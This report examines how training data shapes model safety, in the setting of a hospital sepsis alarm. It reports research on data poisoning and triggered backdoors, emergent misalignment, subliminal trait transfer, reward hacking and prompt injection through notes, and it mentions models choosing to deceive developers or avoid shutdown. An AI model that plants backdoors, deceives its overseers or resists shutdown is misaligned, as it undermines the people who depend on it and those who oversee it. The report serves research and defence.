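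For an intensive-care system, the lack of textbooks and journal articles, many of which are under copyright, may matter more than the lack of blogs. An open licence is not evidence that a text is correct, but it makes the corpus easier to publish and inspect, which helps an assurance case.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering can target a particular subject instead of poor writing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which was between 8 and 10 per cent of documents. A milder version used a classifier, trained partly on experts' labels, to keep some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training.

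The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. They resisted relearning the missing material even after fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. It found that, on the removed subject, extra compute improved the filtered model less than an unfiltered one, so the gap between them widens as models grow.

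This is unusually direct support for an assurance case, because the builders can show both what they removed and that attempts to restore it failed. However, when O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models used it to answer correctly, so a filtered model with a search tool could get around the protection. The tests also used multiple-choice questions about harmless related facts rather than real weapons work.

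A hospital would have to watch for the opposite problem, because a model trained on data filtered for safety might know less about infections than the hospital would expect from its general scores. The blocklist includes words such as "pathogen", which are common in the literature on sepsis.

### Text about AI, and toxic text

Pretraining text can shape how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and gave each thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. For two versions, they added model-written documents about AI systems facing such choices. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training data and covered the scenarios in the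 first column of results but not those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with good examples. Adding the examples only at the end of pretraining produced most of the benefit.

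Average scores across seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points, but the version with good examples throughout lost 11 points on two of the tests. Each version came from a single training run, and picking the better of two options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

Oddly, the model with bad examples ended up less misaligned after post-training than the unfiltered one. That fits *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), in which Li, Chen and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern linked to toxic text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100.

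| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on the toxic text made the model worse before correction, but it also made every correction more effective. Li, Chen and colleagues think that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, which makes toxicity easier to suppress. The advantage shrank when 4chan supplied more than about 10 per cent of the text, and strong steering harmed general language prediction more in the model trained on 4chan. Under strong steering, 38.5 per cent of adversarial prompts succeeded against that model, compared with 46 per cent against the model trained without 4chan,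 but with 200 prompts the difference could be due to chance.

These findings seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where removing text from the training data made models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering affects knowledge and tendencies differently. Precise facts about a virus come from a small number of documents, and a model trained without those documents can't easily reconstruct the facts. Rudeness and deceit require no special facts, so a model can produce them without training on many examples, and may avoid them better if it has learned to recognise them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by filtering both kinds of text from the same model's training data.

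### What makes a model robust

Most of these experiments measured competence on standard tests. Models that learn from images and captions provide better evidence on distribution shift. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. One version of CLIP and an ordinary image classifier both scored about 76 per cent on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60 per cent and the ordinary classifier 25 per cent.

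In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues investigated the cause of CLIP's robustness. CLIP differed from an ordinary classifier in its captions, its training method, and the number and variety of its images. They found the original captions for several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs and trained a model on them the way CLIP was trained, but the model was no more robust than an ordinary classifier. They also trained a model without captions on a more varied collection of images from the web, and it was about as robust as a CLIP-style model trained on the same collection. They concluded that the variety of the images explained most of CLIP's robustness.

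However, adding a weaker data source to a stronger one can make a model less robust. Thao Nguyen and colleagues compared six web collections the same year and found that each helped with different kinds of distribution shift. Mixing two of them usually gave robustness between that of the two alone.

Language models may behave differently, but the result agrees with the theory that correct labels protect a model only in situations the data cover. Expert curation could make a model more robust if the experts added missing kinds of patient, but it would probably make the model less robust if they kept only clear textbook cases.

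### Has anyone pretrained on expert data alone?

No competitive general-purpose language model is publicly known to have been trained on expert data alone. Phi-4's training data relied heavily on model-written text and also included web text. The Common Pile contains much professional writing, but that writing was chosen for its licence, and the dataset also includes online discussions.

Specialist models have come closer. BioMedLM, a 2.7-billion-parameter model released in 2022 by Stanford researchers and the company MosaicML, was trained only on biomedical abstracts and articles. The training data contained about 35 billion tokens, and training repeated them more than eight times. After fine-tuning, BioMedLM could compete with much larger models on some medical exam questions, but it was not a general model. Training a trillion-parameter model on a budget of 20 trillion tokens would require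 repeating the same text about 570 times.

Experts could not write enough new text to fill a pretraining budget of 20 trillion tokens. If 10,000 specialists each wrote 1,000 words a day, they would need about four years to produce 20 billion tokens, a thousandth of that budget. A hospital will therefore have to either accept a small, narrow model trained only on expert text or use a general model and account for web text that no expert has read.

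## What corrupted training data does to a model

Web text that no expert has read will contain mistakes, and somebody may have planted some of them. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues treat imperfect curation and intentional contamination as separate threats in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. A tired doctor's scattered labelling errors largely average out, but an attacker who poisons training data, by deliberately adding harmful examples, can make every example push the model toward the same behaviour. Training text written by another model can also pass on that model's unwanted traits, even when the text has no visible fault.

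### Two hundred and fifty documents

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them. Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be a huge amount of text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025).

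"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

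The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000, while the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The table compares the largest models' corpus with a set of 10,000 expert-written items. The comparison assumes that clean and poisoned documents are equally long and that a reader would recognise a poisoned one.

| | Web corpus | Expert set |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | About 155 million | 10,000 |
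| Share made up by 250 bad items | 0.00016% | 2.5% |
| Random items to read for a 95% chance of finding a bad one | About 1.9 million | About 120 |

An inspector could read 120 items in a day or two. But each item in the expert set is about 15,500 times as large a share of its dataset, so there is far less correct text to outweigh a wrong dose. A small set also depends on fewer people. If 40 doctors each wrote 250 items, one dishonest doctor could supply as many bad items as the attack used.

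Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the attack trained a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Adding good data to a suspect expert dataset may therefore give little protection.

The figure of 250 isn't a general threshold, since gibberish is a simple behaviour and a more complicated one might take more examples. Further training on clean text weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch languages. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training, and leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters.

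### Medical misinformation

An attacker may not need a trigger. In a *Nature Medicine* paper of January 2025, Alber and colleagues planted false medical claims in the Pile, the mostly hand-picked corpus. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing a million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. The Pile already included research papers from the medical database PubMed, but these good sources did not prevent the damage.

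The most popular open benchmarks for medical models also failed to detect the poisoned ones, according to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the research team is based. This is probably because a benchmark averages over many subjects, so errors about one of them hardly change the score. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark performance cannot be the main evidence of safety.

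The team also tried checking the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. This check examines the models' output, so it doesn't require finding the bad training text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that it caught 91.9 per cent of harmful responses and that 81.3 per cent of its warnings were correct. If harmful responses were rarer in a hospital than in the test, a larger share of the warnings would be false. The method seems better suited to checking a claim that an antibiotic treats an infection than a judgement about whether to wait for another lactate result.

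Even perfect training data would not protect a hospital from attacks on a system in use. *Embracing Large Language Models* points out that someone can hide instructions in a web page or clinical note that the model reads. For tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, it describes this risk as often more pressing than poisoned training data.

### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Wrong training data can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the data's subject. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious responses to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

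*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, extended the experiment to eight kinds of advice, including health and law. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and gave each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions, most of them unrelated to its training subject, including what it would do as ruler of the world.

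The copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones. The table gives the misalignment scores for copies trained on different proportions of correct and wrong answers.

| Share of wrong answers | Health advice (subtly wrong) | Computer code |
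|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 0% |
| 75% | 30.5% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 61.5% | 17.7% |

In a 10,000-item expert set, 25 per cent would be 2,500 wrong answers. Competent doctors are unlikely to make that many mistakes, but a faulty labelling rule could produce them. The wrong answers used in training also came from a model instructed to be wrong, not from honest mistakes. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they found broad misalignment only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. In the earlier mathematics experiments, reasoning traces with wrong answers did little harm, but those traces were failed attempts and the researchers measured only problem-solving.

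Wang and colleagues think that models learn many characters from pretraining text, including villains, and that training on bad advice strengthens the villains. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into distinct features, and found one feature that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The feature also became more active when only 5 per cent of the training answers were wrong, before the 44 questions revealed any problem.

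The misalignment was easy to reverse in this experiment. Training the misaligned coding model on 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score from 17.7 to 0.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning could also cause misalignment, as it did in the reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A bad rubric could therefore affect a model's behaviour far outside the rubric's subject.

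The general strength of the effect is less clear. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reproduced it in three families of models, including a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. A commenter on a forum post about that paper objected that the cleanest repeats of Betley's original test on an open model produced only 4 to 6 per cent misaligned answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions, so a short test could easily miss it.

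### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

A careful reader could recognise insecure code or bad health advice, but a model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and ask it to do something unrelated, such as continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on the teacher's answers and ask the student about animals. Cloud and colleagues' students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before, even though the researchers had filtered out references to the trait. Misalignment passed through number lists in the same way.

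*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. A teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences, and another model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. When the teacher's favourite was dolphins, its students chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students trained on paraphrases from the same model with no favourite animal. The gap was still 18.1 points when every sentence criticised dolphins. The effect was also strong for eagles, but small for wolves and elephants and not statistically significant for owls.

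This matters when a model turns doctors' stated reasons into reasoning traces. If that model has an unwanted trait, it might pass the trait on even if it reports every reason faithfully. An intensivist who read all the traces would find nothing wrong.

Researchers disagree about how often subliminal learning would happen outside an experiment. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They found that subliminal learning was strongest with an intermediate number of added parameters and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, differed between training and testing.

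In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they fine-tuned all the weights of a small model. The effect could also pass between different models, though much more weakly. When the teacher and student were copies of the same model from the Pythia family, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference for the animal than any control. Among those students, the median increase in the probability of naming it was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and different orders of training data, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 percentage points.

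Part of the signal may be how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, and the new lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. Reading individual items can't reveal these frequencies because they are a property of the whole dataset.

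### When clean data makes the problem worse

Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data, although in some experiments it weakens it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it produce 5,000 number lists for a user with a particular name. A student model trained on those lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists for other users, written by the same model without the German instruction. A new student trained on the combined set answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt included the first user's name, and never when it didn't.

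The proposed explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the first dataset, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, and the task is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, so the student links German to the name instead.

A simple regression model expresses this as *L* = 1/(1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*)). *L* is the share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the name, *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone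 give an *L* of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises *L* to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

The experiments are broadly consistent with this. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data produced no German. Training longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists also produced none, so the extra training steps were not the cause.

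Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with reward hacking. They trained a model on examples of cheating, each with a prompt that told it to care only about passing the grader. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When cheating examples made up only a fifth of the training set and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7 per cent. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate hardly changed. The language experiments used only two small models and relied almost entirely on LoRA. Very large amounts of poisoned data sometimes produced the effect without any clean data.

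A hospital could create similar conditions by combining charts from several suppliers. If one supplier's charts have a distinctive template and carry a hidden trait, clean charts from the other suppliers might teach the alarm to show that trait only on charts with that template. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing the data, although they have not tested this. An inspector who approved each supplier's data separately could miss the problem. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) likewise showed that passing a safety screen does not prove that training data are harmless.

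### Repeated training on model output

Model-written text can also cause harm without carrying a trait, if each generation of models is trained on the previous generation's output. Suppose one sepsis patient in 1,000 has a rare set of symptoms, and a model writes 1,000 synthetic charts with exactly the right probabilities. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of the charts includes that set of symptoms. If none does, a second model trained only on these charts could not learn about it, and neither could a third trained only on the second's output.

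Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this loss of rare cases in 2024 and called it model collapse. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites their work and a reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who argue that developers can avoid collapse by keeping real data alongside the synthetic data. For a simple linear model, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if each new dataset replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times the first generation's. If developers keep all the earlier data, the error never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's, however many generations follow.

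Inherited traits don't necessarily grow stronger over generations either. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* describes an experiment in which seven traits usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing deteriorated.

The alarm's builders should therefore keep the original charts and mark any notes that an AI system drafted. Otherwise those notes could enter the next training set as if doctors had written them.

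### What each kind of check can catch

Builders can read the data, trace its provenance or test the finished model. Each method works better against some problems than others.

| Problem | Reading the data | Provenance | Testing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental errors | Finds errors that a second expert recognises | Helps find other items from the same person or rule | Finds common errors if the test labels are independent |
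| Planted misinformation | Practical for a small set, not for a web corpus | Identifies text from unvetted sources | Benchmarks can miss it; checks on individual answers find more |
| Backdoor | Finds it if the poisoned items look odd | Narrows the search to certain contributors | Finds it only if a tester uses the trigger or something close to it |
| Subliminal trait | Usually finds nothing | Identifies the model that wrote the data | Finds it if the questions concern the trait and the prompt resembles training |
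| Trait that clean data brings out | Can miss it, especially in separate datasets | Shows which sources the builders combined | Requires tests of the final mixture with each source's templates |
| Model collapse | Finds it by counting rare cases, not by reading single items | Separates original data from model output | Finds it if the tests include enough rare cases |

Software can find problems that a human reader might miss. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) estimates how much each training example affects a model, then compares the estimates before and after reversing the sentiment of the text. This is meant to find poisoned examples that look clean, without knowing the trigger. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes ways to search whole datasets for subliminal signals. A tool like Wang and colleagues'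 sparse autoencoder can also reveal a change inside the model before its answers get worse.

Provenance is most useful when builders can use it to decide what to test. A cryptographic signature can prove that a file hasn't been altered since it was signed, but the file could have been poisoned before then. If the record also includes which model rewrote the doctors' reasoning, the builders can test that model directly for unwanted traits. Gisler and colleagues think this may work even when inspecting the text fails.

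## Audits of datasets and of the companies that supply them

A provenance record helps only if it is true, and builders who buy their data often have only the supplier's claim that it is. An audit tests that claim by having other people check part of the data. In several recent cases, auditors found many faults in data that had already passed expert review.

### How an audit works

Suppose a hospital buys 10,000 charts that a supplier's doctors have labelled for sepsis. Auditors draw 400 at random. Two intensivists who have not seen the supplier's labels judge each chart separately, and a third settles their disagreements. If their final judgement differs from the supplier's label on 32 charts, the estimated error rate is 8 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error for a rate *p* in a random sample of *n* is about 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so the rate for the whole set is probably between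 5.3 and 10.7 per cent.

That range accounts for sampling error but not for the auditors' mistakes. Suppose they catch 70 per cent of the wrong labels and wrongly reject 5 per cent of the correct ones. If the true error rate is *t*, they will report 0.70*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*), so if they report 8 per cent, *t* is only about 4.6 per cent. Auditors can measure their accuracy by mixing in charts with known answers, although few sepsis charts have a certain answer.

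Random sampling is the right way to estimate an error rate, but it finds individual errors slowly. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used software to flag suspicious labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, then asked crowd workers to check them. The workers confirmed that about half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across the ten test sets, and at least 6 per cent in ImageNet. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones on the images with corrected labels, apparently because they had learned to reproduce the labelling mistakes.

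Both kinds of audit miss some problems. Auditors trained in the same tradition as the labellers will approve the mistakes they share. A sample of 400 will probably miss a handful of planted charts. Rechecking labels won't reveal that the dataset contains no transplant recipients; someone has to compare the list of patients with the operational domain.

### Software problems that three experts had approved

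SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real faults in open-source Python programs. The model receives a description of the fault and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the repair works. In 2024 OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a new audit of 138 problems found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them.

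The 138 problems were those that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, not a random sample. Broken problems are hard to solve, so this group was bound to contain a large share of them. The percentage corresponds to 82 problems. If the auditors were right about those 82, at least 16.4 per cent of the full 500 are broken, and the share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

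The tests for most of those 362 problems probably don't reject correct repairs, since o3 passed them reliably. They could instead be so lenient that a wrong repair passes. Choosing problems to audit by o3's failures would tend to miss such tests.

At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests accepted only repairs written in a particular way. For one problem, the repair had to include a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for requirements that were not in the description. For example, one description covered a single fault, while the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

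The first reviewers had no record of a strong model's failures to show them which problems to check, which may explain some of what they missed. The builders of a sepsis alarm could likewise send the test charts that their model keeps getting wrong back to the doctors. But they should also recheck some charts that the model gets right, or they will correct only the errors that lower its score.

The flaws also made successes harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for. The parameter appeared in the program's release notes, and the model's reasoning included details of those notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Bad tests may therefore have rewarded models for remembering published answers.

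### How wrong is Humanity's Last Exam?

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that academics and other specialists wrote for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Contributors could submit only questions that leading models got wrong. This kept out easy questions but also favoured questions with a wrong official answer, since a good model's answer to these will nearly always be marked wrong. Reviewers were unlikely to catch all of these errors, because they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025).

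Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that the organisers made one round of corrections before finalising the question set, removing errors that the public had reported for a reward and questions that a web search could easily answer. The non-profit laboratory FutureHouse then used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29 per cent of these questions had incorrect or misleading answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and that it may not be a gas.

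Other audits of the same questions produced quite different figures.

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with the answer | 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagreed | 25% |
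| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | The answer was wrong or misleading, judged by published research | 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | Experts revised the question, answer or explanation | 46% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | Experts could not settle whether the item was valid | 28% |

The last two rows come from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team passed only 668 questions without changes. Some of the other 73 per cent had correct answers and needed changes only to the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. For questions that needed repair, two outside teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the company's own experts chose or combined them. One chemistry question had been impossible to solve because it gave wrong molecular masses.

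After the revisions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4 to 43.3 per cent. On the items with a corrected question or answer, it rose from 14.4 to 52.5 per cent. Some of this rise may come from the method, since Zhai and colleagues also used leading models' answers to find errors and suggest repairs. A correction that moves the official answer towards the one models tend to give will raise their scores even if the correction is wrong. The experts made the final decisions, which should limit the problem.

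The 689 unsettled questions may matter more for high assurance. Experts disagreed on some of them, and resolving others would take rarer expertise or an outside authority. Zhai and colleagues published these questions with a note on the kind of specialist each one needs. Phan and colleagues have responded to the criticism with HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating.

A supplier who advertises "95 per cent accurate" labels could therefore mean anything from full agreement among reviewers to an absence of complaints. The hospital needs to know how errors were defined as well as the percentage.

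### Licences and disclosure

Auditors can also check whether a dataset's documentation is correct. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their original sources. Popular dataset-hosting sites had left out the licence more than 70 per cent of the time, and over half of the licences they did give were wrong.

A later audit by the same group covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, but more than 80 per cent of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that barred commercial use. A dataset's creator can attach an open licence to material without having the right to do so. If the alarm's builders downloaded a set of sepsis guidelines marked "free to use", they would still have to ask the publishers whether that was true.

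A Stanford-led group of academics produces the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition had new questions and added several companies, so the lower average doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. The index measures only disclosure, so a company that fully describes poor data could still score well.

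### A "clean" model

Microsoft marketed MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model released in June 2026, partly on its data, which makes it a good test of what a provenance claim can mean. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) calls the datasets "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade" and says the company does not rely on opaque data. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* adds that the data are "appropriately licensed". Readers can compare these claims with two longer documents: the technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), and Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a disclosure form the company completed that August when it put the model on the EU market.

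| Claim | What the longer documents add |
|---|---|
| Clean | The data include Common Crawl and Microsoft's own web crawl, with filtering and removal of duplicates |
| Traceable | Microsoft does not publish its full list of datasets or suppliers |
| Appropriately licensed | Microsoft bought some data under agreements and took other text from public websites that had not opted out |
| No distillation from other companies' models | Microsoft put no model-written text into pretraining on purpose, but used its own models' output in post-training |

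Microsoft AI's pretraining used 30 trillion tokens, of which 54.6 per cent were code, 14.9 per cent general web text, and 3.1 per cent books and journals. The science and mathematics categories also included web text. The company says only that it tried to remove AI-written pages from what it collected. Some probably remain, since the crawl continued until late 2025.

The rule against distillation is the most specific of the claims, and the documents are consistent on it. It doesn't seem to have made the model much less capable, since the model solved 52.8 per cent of SWE-bench Pro, the test that OpenAI now recommends in place of SWE-bench Verified. For an assurance case, the rule removes other companies' models as a source of hidden traits. Traits could still come from Microsoft's own models, which generated training data for mathematics, science, software and safety, and in some cases generated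 reasoning to go with answers from people. An inspector who knew that a person had written an answer might wrongly assume that the same person had written the reasoning.

"Licensed" is harder to defend as a description of the whole corpus. Microsoft says that its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website can tell crawlers to stay away, and that it excludes pages behind paywalls. But a site doesn't grant a licence by failing to object, whether or not the law requires one, and the company confirms that the data include protected material. It also used conversations from its Copilot assistant as prompts in post-training, unless users had opted out.

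The documents also give different end dates for the training data. The model card gives July 2025. The technical report includes books and journals up to March 2026, and the data summary mentions datasets collected as late as July 2026, a month after the release. The version sold in Europe from August may have had further training, but Microsoft doesn't explain the difference. The date would matter for a sepsis system because a model whose data ended in July 2025 could have been trained only on the old SOFA score, which changed that October.

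The data may well be "traceable" inside Microsoft. The company describes checks on its suppliers' rights to their data, and its engineers can presumably trace a document to its source. A hospital can't, because the suppliers are confidential. The hospital would be relying on Microsoft's audit of its own data rather than on evidence it could show an inspector.

### Buying expertise

Developers buy some of their data from companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake AI, which recruit doctors, lawyers, engineers, bankers and academics, usually as contractors. These experts write difficult questions and model answers, draft rubrics, compare models' replies and build simulated office tasks. Microsoft AI states in its technical report that it commissioned worked solutions to graduate-level problems for its private tests, bought programming problems, and had annotators from several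 vendors judge which answers they preferred. Surge's raters also compared Microsoft AI's model with a rival model on 1,276 tasks.

Suppliers usually check candidates' qualifications, interview them (sometimes with an AI interviewer) and set a trial task. Another contractor may then review the work. Surge AI's account of how it checks its rubrics is one of the more detailed public descriptions, but the company is describing its own process and gives no independent error rate.

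The same caution applies to workforce figures. In October 2025 Mercor said that it had more than 30,000 contractors, paid them over $1.5 million a day, and paid $85 an hour on average. At that rate, $1.5 million pays for about 17,600 hours of work a day, or about 35 minutes per contractor. Most contractors were therefore probably not working on a given day, and the total number is a poor guide to how many specialists, such as cardiologists, a customer could get.

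Expert work is expensive, but auditing a sample of it can add little to the price. Suppose a hospital buys 10,000 patient assessments from a supplier whose doctors charge a modest $150 an hour. If each assessment takes one doctor an hour to write and another 20 minutes to review, the set would cost $2 million before the supplier's own charges. Having two more doctors audit 400 of them, each spending 20 minutes per assessment, would add $40,000, or 2 per cent, and give the hospital an error rate that didn't come from the supplier.

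### Contractors who use AI

A contractor paid by the task can save time by having a language model do it. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent had used a language model. In a later study on another platform, the estimate was about 30 per cent. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste roughly halved that share.

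These were ordinary crowd workers doing low-paid tasks, so the rates may not apply to specialists whom a supplier has interviewed and pays well. There is less evidence about expert programmes. *Inc.* magazine reported in June 2025, based on internal documents, that a Scale AI project for Google meant to use experts had received large amounts of spam, including reasoning written with ChatGPT. Scale disputed the report and said it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data. The documents are evidence that the problem occurred, but not of how much bad work reached Google.

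Such work would defeat much of a hospital's purpose in paying doctors. The answers might be correct, but they would add little to what a model could already produce, and they could carry that model's hidden traits. The provenance record would also be false, since it would name a doctor as the author.

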